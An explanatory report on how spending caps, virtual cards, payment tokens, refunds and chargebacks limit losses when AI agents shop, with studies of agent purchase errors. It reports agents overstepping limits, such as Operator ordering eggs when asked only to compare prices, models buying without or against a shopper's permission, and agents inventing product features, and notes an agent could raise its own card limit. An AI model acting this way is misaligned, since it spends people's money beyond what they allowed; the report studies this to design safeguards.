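# How spending limits, virtual cards and chargebacks cover the mistakes of AI agents that pay

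## What happens when an AI agent pays, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on a user's behalf, and by late 2026 those actions include buying things. The user describes a goal, and the agent picks a product, places the order and pays from the user's card or account. To limit the harm from agents' mistakes, payment companies and AI companies rely mostly on tools older than agents: budgets, card numbers that work once or at one shop, refunds from merchants, and the right to dispute a card charge. Banks and card networks designed these tools around people who do their own shopping, thieves who steal card numbers and merchants who fail to deliver, not around agents that buy the wrong thing. Speakers from Google Cloud, Stripe and Visa told an advisory council that agents' payments raise questions of trust, accountability and auditability, according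 to the New York Fed's *IAC December 2025 Minutes* (2025).

OpenAI launched one such product, ChatGPT Wallet, on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI calls it the first wallet that both keeps users' real card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). For now, only US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro can use it, through OpenAI's "dots" agents, though 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

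### One purchase, step by step

In a series on commerce by agents, the law firm FBT Gibbons uses the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter. If the filter is for a refrigerator, the price cap is $40 and the agent pays with a credit card, the purchase goes roughly as follows.

The instruction goes to the agent platform, the company that builds or runs the agent. The platform has both the user's own words and the agent's interpretation of them, which may differ.

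The agent then searches shops, compares filters and fills a cart. The merchant receives an order with an item, a price of $38 and a delivery address. It does not usually see what the customer asked the agent to buy, so it cannot know that this customer's refrigerator takes a different filter.

Next the agent needs a credential, something the merchant will accept as payment. The agent could type in the number printed on the card, but that number could then leak or be used for other purchases. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI avoids this. The user saves a card in the wallet, which then shows what each order contains, how much it costs and which card will pay for it. The purchase goes ahead only if the user approves it with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute number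 with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number.

The merchant now sends a payment request to its acquirer, which Stripe's *How payment transaction processing works* defines as the institution that holds the merchant's account. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, which passes it to the issuer, the bank or company that gave the user the card. The payments company Increase lists only three required details in such a request: card number, expiry date and amount. The issuer checks the account, the card's status and its own risk rules, then approves or declines the request, as Silicon Canals explains. With an approval, called the authorization, the issuer sets $38 aside, but the merchant does not have the money yet.

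During clearing and settlement, the merchant gathers its approved sales into a file, the network re-sorts the entries and sends them to the issuers, and the funds move to the merchant's side. This usually takes one to three business days, according to Stripe's *How credit card transaction processing works*. The merchant ships the filter on its own schedule. Merchants who take payment through ChatGPT Wallet keep control of fulfillment, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

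One company can fill several of these roles (American Express runs a network and also issues cards), but in the usual case the knowledge of a purchase lies scattered like this:

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it normally sees | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the instruction, holds the card | The request, the card statement, the goods on arrival | The offers the agent passed over |
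| Agent platform | Runs the agent | The instruction, the search, the cart | The real card number, if a token replaces it |
| Merchant | Sells and ships | The order, the address, the delivery | The instruction |
| Acquirer | Handles the merchant's card payments | The merchant, the amount | The instruction, usually the items |
| Card network | Carries the messages, sets the rules | The merchant's category, the amount | The instruction, usually the items |
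| Issuer | Approves or declines, bills the user | The account, the merchant's category, the amount | The instruction, usually the items |

The last row matters because the issuer makes the final decision before money moves and knows almost nothing about the product. Visa's *Protecting legal commerce* (2022), written during a public argument over gun shops, explains that each merchant has a four-digit code for its type of business and that Visa cannot see which items a customer buys. Increase's *Seeing like a network* notes that the code reflects who the merchant claims to be, not what the cardholder is doing, so even the code is only a rough guide.

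Merchants can, however, attach item lines to some card payments. Checkout.com's *Submit Level 2 or Level 3 data* allows up to 50 items for Visa and Mastercard and four for American Express, with at most 26 characters to describe each. Adyen's *Enhanced scheme data* describes a separate data type for airlines. But an issuer that could read "refrigerator filter, 1 unit" would still not know which filter the user asked for, and knowing that an agent placed the order would not help much. The first version of AP2, Google's open protocol for agents' payments, calls for a signal to the network and issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present. Sharing anything more about the instruction depends on the user's consent and on the network's or issuer's own contracts.

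As a result, each company can verify only the part it sees, as Luitel (2026) observes in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. In a dispute, the merchant can produce an order, the platform an instruction and the payment service a charge. Even if all three records are accurate, nothing in them links the charge to the task the user set.

The same gaps cause good purchases to fail. Many fraud systems look for automated buyers, and an agent is one. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these systems may flag legitimate purchases, which are then declined or cancelled. FBT Gibbons points out a related difficulty with card rules, which divide payments into those the cardholder starts and those the merchant starts later under earlier permission. An agent that buys days after its instruction fits neither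 category. When the purchase of a filter is wrongly declined, the user loses some time and perhaps a good price, but the expensive mistakes are among the purchases that go through.

### Before and after the money moves

A spending limit caps the loss before the agent pays. The platform, the network or the issuer refuses any charge above a set amount or outside a set group of merchants, whatever the agent's reason for the purchase. With a total limit of $40, the user in the filter example can lose at most $40. The limit doesn't prevent losses within that amount, so the agent could still buy a useless filter for $38.

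When approval is required, the agent presents the cart and no payment goes out until the user agrees. Unlike a spending limit, this lets the user check the product itself, though it helps only if the user notices the error. It also takes up the attention that the agent was supposed to save. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within spending limits, categories or time periods that they approve in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* already describes such a mode, in which the user approves only a set of constraints, and the agent later chooses the particular purchase and signs for it itself.

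Refunds and chargebacks both return money after a payment, and people often confuse them with each other and with a cancelled charge. Cancelling a charge, also called voiding an authorization, cancels the issuer's approval before the merchant has collected the money, so the issuer releases the funds and no payment takes place. A refund is money the merchant sends back, in full or in part, after collecting the payment. A chargeback forces the money back through the card network after the payer disputes the charge with the issuer, even if the merchant objects.

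Which of these is available depends on timing. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a merchant cannot refund a payment it has not yet collected and must cancel it instead. So a user who notices the wrong filter ten minutes after the order has to ask the merchant for a void. Stripe's *Issuing*, a help page on reversals, states that Stripe cannot cancel a pending authorization itself. If the merchant never collects the payment, the hold expires after seven days for most merchants and after 31 days for hotels, airlines, cruise lines and car rental companies.

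An agent's involvement changes little about refunds. Stripe's *Handle orders from agents* says that merchants who already use Stripe's standard payment software can keep their existing refund process without changes. This is convenient for merchants, but it also means that a purchase the agent got wrong goes through the same refund process, on the same terms, as one the customer regrets.

### Four kinds of failure

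A user who wants money back has to give a reason, and the reasons that agents create do not all resemble the old ones.

In an unauthorized charge, someone with no authority from the payer spends the payer's money. The first version of AP2 includes a scenario in which a fraudster takes over a user's account and orders goods through the user's own agent.

In a merchant failure, the merchant does not deliver, delivers something different from what it described, or charges the wrong amount. For example, the agent orders the correct filter and the merchant takes the $38, but nothing arrives.

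A purchase outside the instructions is one that the user's recorded instructions didn't allow. In Luitel's hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway.

A misjudged purchase stays within the recorded instructions and arrives as ordered, but the user did not want it. In FBT Gibbons's version of the filter story, the user asks for a replacement filter without giving a model number or price cap, and the agent can end up buying the wrong one at double the price.

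The user in Luitel's story gave the agent access to a means of payment, so the agent that overstepped is not a thief, though the user may well feel robbed. FBT Gibbons describes such disputes as authorized access combined with disputed execution, and suspects that US rules on unauthorized transfers may not cover them.

The line between a purchase outside the instructions and a misjudged one is harder to draw, because it depends on what the user wrote down. If the user had recorded the refrigerator's model number, buying the same wrong filter would have fallen outside the instructions. Approval can also shift the line. AP2's first version includes an example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approves the final cart without noticing, the signed record lists blue shoes, and the user has expressly allowed a purchase that departed from the original request. If the agent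 buys the shoes on its own, comparing the signed instruction with the cart should reveal the discrepancy.

AP2's scenarios are meant as a guide, not a binding contract, since each payment network sets its own liability rules. They also include users who make a purchase and later call it fraud to get a refund, so merchants and issuers have reason to want more than the payer's word about what the agent was supposed to do.

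### The $5,000 vacation

Real mistakes can be hard to classify. In the Fortune essay *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes a user who asks an agent to plan a family vacation within a budget of $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that "quietly strips out checked bags." Wagman describes every payment as authorized, which here seems to mean both that the issuer approved it and that the user had agreed to let the agent spend. Every merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

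No thief is involved, so none of this is an unauthorized charge. On Wagman's terms, none of it is a merchant failure either, though that depends largely on what "quietly" means. If the airline's agent stated the change and the user's agent accepted it, the airline sold what it described. If the airline's agent concealed the change, the user could argue that the fare was not as described, and the problem with the bags would then count as a merchant failure.

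The rest depends on the user's exact instruction, which the example leaves out. If the user had recorded the dates, the flights are a purchase outside the instructions. If the user wrote "a weekend in June" but had a particular one in mind, they are a misjudged purchase. The nonrefundable fare would itself break the instructions if the user had recorded a condition such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me," which Wagman suggests users should be able to do. Without that condition, the agent's choice of fare was defensible, though it makes the wrong weekend much more expensive to undo.

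The bags are classified like the dates, by whether the record required them. The hotel is harder to classify, because even the exact words might not settle it. A booking 40 minutes away would be outside an instruction to stay "within a ten-minute walk of the beach," but reasonable people could disagree about whether it is "near the beach." If the record contained only a request for a family vacation under $5,000, the flights, the hotel and, barring concealment by the airline, the bags are all misjudged purchases.

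Wagman's essay describes a trip that is nothing like what the user asked for, which sounds like a breach of instructions, but then attributes the failure to the agent's judgment.

A $5,000 limit would not have prevented any of this, since nothing in the story suggests that the agent overspent. Requiring the user to approve each booking might have caught the mistake about the weekend, but would have caught the missing bags only if the screen mentioned them. Wagman names five parties who could bear the loss: the user, if the request was unclear; the company behind the model, if the model misunderstood a clear request; a merchant whose own agent bargained for a worse deal; the platform that ranked the options; and the payment provider. Wagman thinks no rule currently decides among them. That may be true of a misjudged hotel booking but not of a stolen account or a filter that never ships, so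 we need to check which mechanism, if any, covers each kind of failure: an unauthorized charge, a merchant failure, a purchase outside the instructions and a misjudged purchase.

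## How do budgets, merchant locks and single-use cards limit a loss?

Budgets, merchant locks and single-use cards all act after the merchant requests approval for a charge and before any money moves. The issuer, or a company working for it, checks the request against preset rules and declines the charge if it breaks one. But the rules can only use information in the request, mainly the merchant and the amount.

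### From a new card to a captured payment

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains how a business can create virtual cards, which are card numbers without physical cards, and give them to agents. The agents may work for the business itself or, if it runs a platform, for its customers.

The business creates a card and attaches rules to it. One of Stripe's examples is a card for a travel-booking agent that works only at airlines and hotels. Another has limits of $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. The business can also attach notes, such as the number of the order the agent is working on and the supplier it should use. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, if the business sets no limit, Stripe caps the card at $500 a day. Stripe also caps every charge at $10,000. A business can ask support to switch these defaults off.

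The agent then enters the card number on a merchant's checkout page, and the merchant's request travels through the card network to Stripe. In Stripe's sample request, the amount is $99 and the merchant is "Acme Supplies" in San Francisco, with category code 5045, which covers computers and software. A second sample adds a fraud score and shows whether the postal code and security code matched. Neither request has a field for what the agent is buying.

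According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks that the business has enough money in its balance, that the card is active and that the charge fits the spending rules, and it declines the charge at once if any check fails. Otherwise, if the business has set up its own check, Stripe forwards the request with the business's notes and waits two seconds for an answer. The business's software can compare the merchant's name with the supplier in the notes, or decline the charge because the agent has tried to pay ten times in a minute. If no answer arrives in time, Stripe follows the default the business chose. Declining by default is safer, but it blocks some legitimate purchases when the business's server is slow.

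Two seconds is enough time for a program to approve a purchase but too short for a person, so any human approval has to come before the agent holds a working card number. Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, works this way. The agent submits a request to spend and receives a one-time card or token only after the user agrees (Hill, *Giving agents the ability to pay*).

Once Stripe has approved the charge, the merchant captures the payment, meaning that it collects the money. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, captures of approved charges always succeed, so no spending control can stop them. The business's own check doesn't run, and switching off the card has no effect. Privacy.com, which sells virtual cards to consumers, can't take back an approval either (*Can I cancel a transaction made using a Privacy Card*). A user who notices a mistake and freezes the card therefore blocks the agent's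 later purchases but not the one already approved.

### What the different cards and tokens can restrict

*AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared* (Ferraro, 2025), which comes from Privacy.com's marketing department, recommends the company's cards for agents' everyday purchases. Users can cap spending per purchase, per day, month or year, or in total (*How do Privacy Card specific spending limits work*). They can also choose a card that works only at one merchant, in one category or for one purchase.

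Ramp's *Agent Cards* describes a narrower product for companies. The agent gets a new card number at the time of purchase. The number works at one merchant, up to the amount the agent requested, and expires after the first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. Ramp also blocks 13 merchant categories, including pharmacies, dating services, securities brokers and betting.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard from OpenAI and Stripe for orders that agents place, replaces the card number with a Shared Payment Token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent platform creates the token from the user's saved payment method and limits it to one seller, one currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The seller can charge the token but sees only limited details, such as the card's brand and last four digits. The platform can revoke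 the token at any time, and the seller then can't create a payment with it. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lets one seller take up to $10 within 24 hours, so a thief who copied it would have little use for it.

These caps on single purchases don't stop the agent from overspending, though, because they follow the price it chooses. In Stripe's description, the platform sets the token's maximum to match the order total, and Ramp's card takes its cap from the amount the agent requests. If the agent picks a filter at double the usual price, the cap doubles too. The cap does stop the merchant, or a thief, from taking more than the agreed price. Only a limit that the user or company set beforehand can stop the agent from agreeing to too much. At Ramp, that limit is the fund, a budget that the agent's cards draw on.

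Visa and Mastercard offer payment tokens for agents that work across many shops. An agent can use one at any seller that takes agents' payments, in line with what the customer intended, says Stripe's Viraj Gupta in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. The restrictions therefore have to come from the instruction sent with the token. Bank of America's developer guide to Visa's system lists fields for the amount above which to decline a payment, a description of the purchase and an end time. Users can also preset merchant categories or ask for approval prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* covers transaction limits and validity periods, and lets the retailer see data on the basket's contents.

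| Card or token | Limit on amount | Limit on merchant | Limit on time or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Issuing card | Per purchase or per period | Categories and countries; single merchants in a private preview or through the business's own check | A set number of payments |
| Privacy.com card | Per purchase, per period or in total | One merchant or one category | One purchase, or open until the user closes it |
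| Ramp Agent Card | The amount requested, within the fund's budget | One merchant, with 13 categories blocked | First authorization or 12 hours |
| Shared Payment Token | A maximum per token | One seller | Expiry time, or when the maximum runs out |
| Visa agent token | Decline threshold in the instruction | Categories the user presets | End time in the instruction |
| Mastercard agent token | Transaction limits | Many sellers, within the customer's instruction | Validity period |

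### Charges that get past the cap

A merchant can collect more than the card issuer approved. For example, a restaurant may get approval for $50 and collect $60 after the tip (*What is a "settlement overage" or "force post"?*, from the card company Greenlight). The gap can be much larger at fuel pumps. Some request approval for $1 and then submit the full price of the fuel, which posts to the account even if it exceeds the limit (*Why did a transaction post that was above the Limit set?*, from the bank CBNA).

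Stripe's remedy is to compare the approved amount with the amount charged and dispute the difference. In its example, the merchant had approval for $75 but took $92, so the business's software files a dispute for $17. The software can do this without human help, but the business must submit the dispute within 110 days after the transaction clears. A dispute over a tip that the user agreed to should fail, so it makes sense to set caps a little low for merchants that add tips.

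The business can often control the charges that hotels add. If a guest with a $100 hold orders $20 of room service, the hotel can ask for approval of the extra $20. Stripe treats this as a new request, and if the business declines it, the hold stays at $100.

A merchant makes a forced capture when it collects money without any authorization. In *Force Posts*, Privacy.com says it cannot block these charges, even on a card that has a limit or that the user has closed. It says merchants mostly use them when they face a serious loss from fraud, such as when someone rents a car and doesn't return it. The only remedy Privacy.com offers is for the customer to contact support.

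A forced capture can also go through on a single-use card. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes a case in which Stripe approves a $15 purchase and cancels the card, and the merchant then forces through another $5. Network rules require Stripe to process the second charge, and the business may have to dispute it. A single-use card therefore allows one approved purchase, which usually, but not always, results in one charge. Software that looks for overcharges by comparing each capture with its authorization should also flag captures that have no authorization.

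If Stripe times out or hits an error when it responds to the card network, the network may make the decision instead, and may approve a charge that Stripe had declined. The merchant can then capture the money even though Stripe never set it aside. Businesses with their own range of card numbers can configure the rules that the network follows when this happens.

Stripe applies daily and monthly limits by adding up earlier purchases, and it says this total can lag by up to 30 seconds. An agent might make several purchases in that time, though a person rarely would. If an agent sends five $60 orders almost at once on a card with a $100 daily limit, more than one could get through. A limit on each purchase would still work, because it needs no running total. A business can also keep its own count and use it in the two-second check. A small prepaid balance gives some extra protection, because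 Stripe holds money from it for each charge it approves.

An agent can also spend twice its daily limit within minutes if the limit resets at a fixed time. Stripe starts its daily periods at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. An agent with a $500 daily limit could spend $500 just before that and another $500 just after. Privacy.com avoids this by counting a day as the last 24 hours. Its monthly limits reset every 30 days, with a six-day buffer because some subscription merchants bill at uneven intervals.

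With Ramp's *Flexible Limits*, an administrator can add a percentage to a fund's budget so that small overruns go through. A $500 limit with a 10% buffer becomes a $550 limit, but employees see only the $500. According to Ramp's *Decline Buffers*, the buffer applies only if the fund's earlier spending hasn't exceeded the base limit, so an agent can't use it repeatedly. An estimate of how much an agent could lose should still include the buffer.

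### Merchant locks that are wider than they look

A category lock checks the merchant's category code, not the item being bought. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* says that category rules prevent purchases such as gift cards. That works for a shop that sells little else, but a supermarket has the same code whether the agent buys milk or a $200 gift card. Locking the card to a single merchant prevents gift card purchases elsewhere, but if that merchant is the supermarket, the agent can still buy one there.

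A Stripe spending limit can apply to a single category, such as $40 a week for fast food, but it doesn't restrict spending in other categories. A business that wants an agent to spend up to $40 a week on fast food and nothing elsewhere also has to add fast food to a list of allowed categories, which blocks the rest.

Locking a card to a single merchant requires a way to recognize that merchant. Stripe is testing a control based on merchants' identification numbers with selected customers, and other businesses can compare the merchant's name in their own check. Privacy.com relies on the merchant descriptor, the short name that appears in the list of transactions. Its *Merchant-Locked Cards* explains that a new card has no lock until the first purchase, and then locks to that merchant. This suits a person who opens a card while checking out, but an agent that buys from the wrong shop first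 will lock the card to that shop. A user could make the first purchase personally, or set a low limit until the lock is in place.

Large marketplaces weaken the lock further. Amazon's charges may appear as "Amazon.com" or "AMAZON MKTPL*", and Privacy.com accepts both on the same card because otherwise half of a customer's ordinary Amazon orders might fail. But the second name covers many independent sellers, so a card that works only at Amazon still lets the agent buy the filter from any of them, including one that sells bad copies.

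The Shared Payment Token is a possible remedy. Besides the main seller's identifier, the agent platform can add a second one for a particular seller or cart. Stripe's example is a single business on a larger platform. This only helps if the marketplace passes such identifiers along and the agent platform uses them.

### Subscriptions, spare cards and refunds

Subscriptions turn one mistake into a series of charges. If an agent signs up for a free trial with one of Privacy.com's single-use cards, the merchant may check the card with a $0 request. *Single-Use Cards* explains that the card stays open for 24 hours after such a request, so that the user can still make a real purchase, and then closes. Privacy.com then declines the charge for the first paid month. With a merchant-locked card, which Privacy.com recommends for subscriptions, the charges would continue up to the card's limit.

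Stripe lets recurring charges through even after a card expires, so the business has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to stop them. Ramp's Agent Cards don't have this problem because they don't support subscriptions or other charges to a stored card.

Shared Payment Tokens can also be charged more than once. According to Lago's *Shared payment tokens*, a guide for users of its billing software, later invoices are charged to the token automatically until it expires or reaches its maximum. A token with a $100 maximum and a late expiry date could pay several $20 invoices. The platform can prevent this by setting the maximum to the first invoice's amount and choosing a short expiry time, or by revoking the token.

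However, declining a renewal charge doesn't cancel the subscription. Privacy.com makes the same point about rental cars, where a customer who closes the card still has to pay. If the agent accepted valid terms for a year, the merchant may still be owed the money.

If an agent has many cards open at once, the limit on each card doesn't cap its total spending. Ten cards with a limit of $150 each give it access to $1,500. The remedy is a limit that covers all the cards together. Stripe can apply one across a cardholder's cards, and Ramp's fund serves the same purpose. Privacy.com has account-wide limits, which *Transaction didn't go through?* lists among the reasons for declined charges. Link has wallet limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*.

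None of these limits helps much if the agent can change it. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* page lists the tools that connect the AI model Claude to Privacy.com, including one for creating cards and another for changing a card's spending limit. An agent with both could raise its own card's limit or open another card, unless the user withholds those tools or has to confirm their use. Privacy.com's account-wide limits would still apply. The financial company Mercury is stricter. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, a human creates each of Mercury's agent cards, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. That seems the right design, since a confused agent might otherwise try to get around a declined charge.

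Single-use cards close before most refunds arrive, but providers seem able to return the money anyway. Privacy.com sends it to the bank account or card that funds the virtual card, even if the user has closed the virtual one (*How do refunds work?*). Ramp also returns refunds to the original funding source, and Stripe says that cancelled cards can still receive refunds in several situations. If a refund to a Privacy.com card fails because of a processing delay, the merchant usually tries again within a day or two. If the merchant doesn't retry and can't help, the customer can dispute the original charge.

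Stripe tries to match each refund with the original purchase, but it sometimes picks the wrong purchase or finds no match. An agent that tracks its own refunds could therefore record a purchase as refunded when it wasn't.

### How much can a user lose?

There are two useful sums. The first gives the most that an agent could spend if everything went wrong:

*Worst-case exposure = the sum of all open caps, or the overall cap if that is lower.*

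The second gives the average loss from mistakes after refunds and chargebacks:

*Expected unrecovered loss = purchases × error rate × average price × share not recovered.*

In this invented example, an agent makes 40 purchases a month, each on a separate card capped at $150. It gets 3% of purchases wrong, the average price is $80, and the user recovers 60% of the money spent on mistakes. The expected loss is 40 × 0.03 × $80 × 0.40, or $38.40 a month. The worst case is 40 × $150, or $6,000. An overall cap of $1,000 a month would reduce the worst case to that amount.

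The formula doesn't count the legitimate purchases that a $1,000 monthly cap would block. Forty purchases at $80 come to $3,200, so the issuer would start declining them after about the twelfth. A user who wants all 40 needs a monthly cap of at least $3,200, which is still much better than $6,000. A weekly cap of $800 would allow about the same spending over four weeks and limit the loss in any one week to $800, but it reduces the total loss only if someone checks the purchases every week.

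Overcharges and forced captures can push the loss above the worst case, because the caps don't apply to them. The expected loss is also accurate only if its inputs are. The average price of a mistake may be higher than the average price of a purchase, because choosing something too expensive is a common mistake.

An expected loss of $38.40 a month may be less than the value of the time the agent saves, but whether it is tolerable also depends on how the mistakes are spread across months. If each purchase independently has a 3% chance of going wrong, about 30% of months have no mistakes and only about one in 150 has five or more. Four mistakes at $80 each, with 60% recovered, cost $128, so the monthly loss would rarely exceed that.

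But many of an agent's mistakes share a cause, so one fault can spoil every purchase until someone notices. The agent may have stored an old address or the wrong refrigerator model, or a software update may have changed how it reads product pages. Ferraro mentions users of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, who ran up unexpected charges because they had set up tasks incorrectly.

If the agent works perfectly in 97% of months and a single fault ruins all 40 purchases in the other 3%, the average error rate is still 3% and the expected loss is still $38.40. But the user loses nothing in most months and $1,280 in a bad one, after recovering 60% of the $3,200 spent. If all 40 orders went to one shop that doesn't accept returns, the user could lose the whole $3,200. If the fault also made the agent choose the most expensive item under each cap, the loss would approach $6,000.

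For a user with modest savings, the worst case is therefore a better guide to what to allow than the average. A large company could usually rely on the average, because one customer's bad month would barely affect the total across thousands of customers. The average is less reliable for an agent platform, because its customers may all depend on the same model. With 100,000 customers, each with a $1,000 cap (again invented numbers), a single bad update could put up to $100 million of purchases at risk in the same month.

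### The right amount at the right shop

Ramp's claim that a card for a single transaction "eliminates any risk of error or overspending" is mostly fair about overspending but wrong about error. Even if the user caps the card at $40 and locks it to one trusted appliance shop, the agent can still buy the wrong $38 filter there, and the issuer will approve the charge because it fits every rule.

How well these controls work depends on what went wrong. They work best against a thief who has copied the card number, because a number that has expired or works at only one shop is nearly worthless to them. When a merchant fails to deliver, the cap limits the loss but doesn't get the filter shipped. The card declines a purchase outside the user's instructions only if the instruction was about price, place or time and someone set it as a rule on the card. A card can enforce "under $40" but not "for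 my refrigerator." A misjudged purchase goes through unless it also costs too much or comes from a merchant that the lock excludes.

More data could narrow this gap. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* describes recording what the customer intends to buy to verify that the agent follows the instruction, and Mastercard's basket data could support a similar comparison. Combined with a signed record of the user's instruction, this data might let a payment company catch an agent buying blue shoes when the user asked for red. It could catch the wrong filter only if the user had recorded the refrigerator's model number and someone checked that the filter fits. Without that information, limiting how much the agent can spend and where can keep the loss from a wrong filter small, but the user still has to notice the mistake and return the filter.

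## How often do AI agents buy the wrong thing?

The error rate depends heavily on the model. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 current models in November 2026 on 80 payment tasks each. The three best models failed one task, and the weakest failed 44. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for real orders. Most of the mistakes, in tests and in the few documented cases, cost less than the user was willing to spend, so a card's spending limit would not have blocked them.

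### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In the best-documented real case, from February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to run the search. It then ordered a carton, which arrived at his door. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* puts the bill at $31.43 and notes that Fowler had asked for a price comparison, not a purchase.

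Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations." This suggests that Fowler's eggs were not the only case. Yash Kumar of OpenAI admitted to AARP, an American organization for older people, that the early Operator "fails miserably at a lot of things."

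Fowler told the agent to find eggs, so buying them went beyond its instructions. Neither a $40 limit nor a card locked to a grocery service Fowler already used would have stopped the purchase. The safeguard failed because it relied on the agent to ask for approval. ChatGPT Wallet avoids this weakness because an agent can't get a payment token without asking.

### Buying when the user would rather be asked

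Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had a similar weakness in a simulated shop. *ShopSimulator* (2026) attributes nearly 80% of the model's errors at the "buy now" step to buying without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had said no. Because this is a share of errors rather than of all purchases, it doesn't show how often the model bought the wrong thing.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) come closer to measuring a rate in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They wrote 270 shopping cases, each with a shopper's history, a request, a candidate product or hotel room, its price relative to the shopper's limit, and the return policy. Fifteen people played the shopper and decided whether the agent could buy automatically, had to ask first, or couldn't buy. Sixteen models then got the same cases, with a prompt saying that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want unnecessary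 interruptions.

When a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway in between 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 87% of cases. Of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro bought in 42% of these cases and GPT-5.5 in 51%.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because the prompt pushed the models toward buying and the human judges were cautious. Even when the product suited the shopper, had a normal price and could be returned, the judges withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. They also disagreed a great deal. But the models bought 89% of the items that the case described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. In 60% of the purchases made despite weak evidence on the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe runs narrow, the model's own output had described that evidence as missing or conflicting.

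Price was the exception, as the models bought items costing 20% more than the shopper's stated limit in only 0.4% of cases. Below the limit, price hardly mattered. Under the more permissive instructions, the models bought 91% to 99% of the time, whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit. A limit written into the instruction therefore seems to work much like a cap on the card, in that it prevents most purchases above the limit but not wrong purchases below it.

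Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's choices into a short list of rules, such as asking before any final sale, and gave the list to the models. The rate of unwanted purchases fell to between 11% and 48%. The test favored the models, since the rules came from the same cases they then faced. Without the rules, an unwanted purchase is mostly an error of judgment, but when a written rule requires the agent to ask first, buying without asking breaks its instructions.

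But asking the user first doesn't always prevent the mistake. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), many actions outside the original request went through because users approved them when the agent asked.

### Misread requests and invented features

An agent with permission to buy can still choose the wrong product. *Shopping Companion* (2026) uses a language model to sort 69 failed GPT-5 shopping runs by cause. In 27, the agent claimed that a product had a feature, such as being "pet-safe," without checking, usually because the product's title suggested it. In nine, it returned several products when the task called for exactly one. In eight, it made up or misattributed specifications, prices or product details, and in seven it invented a user preference.

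Buying the wrong refrigerator filter would belong in the first group if the product title named the right brand and the agent never opened the list of compatible models. The merchant would not be at fault if the page described the filter correctly.

Orders with several items are harder still. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 291 simulated orders, such as a group meal or the parts for a gaming computer, with delivery fees and five or six coupons to choose from. The best model, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, succeeded on 61.2%. Success also required the best use of coupons and a clear, accurate explanation, so this score understates how often the model chose the right items. Its basket met all the user's requirements in 83.8% of tasks and the budget in 86.3%. Without extended reasoning, those figures dropped to 64.9% and 61.9%.

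GPT-5.5 missed the budget in about one task in seven in Li and colleagues' test, while the models tested by Shimizu and colleagues almost never exceeded a ceiling. This is probably because Shimizu and colleagues told the models how the price compared with the limit, whereas Li and colleagues made them work out the total. A cap on the card helps here because it doesn't rely on the agent's arithmetic. It wouldn't catch every miss that Li and colleagues counted, since some of their budgets were ranges and a basket could fail by costing too little.

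Sometimes the merchant's page leaves out information the agent needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget but can't tell, even after reading the whole rate page, whether the final charge will fit. A careful agent would stop and ask. If it books anyway, a later dispute may depend on what the page showed at the time, and the user probably never saw that page.

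Many failed tests involve no purchase. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), one agent used up its allowed turns in 63% of trials without taking the steps needed to complete the cart. This kind of failure takes up the user's time but loses them no money. The study reports it separately from over-purchasing, a distinction that a single success rate would hide.

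### The first offer and the top row

Agents can also choose badly among products that all seem to qualify. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University built a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, scored each purchase as:

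*Utility = value × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the business offers everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so a meal that costs $15 on average has a value of $30. Buying it for $15 from a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $15. Buying it for the same price from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer required gives −$15, because the meal then counts as worth nothing.

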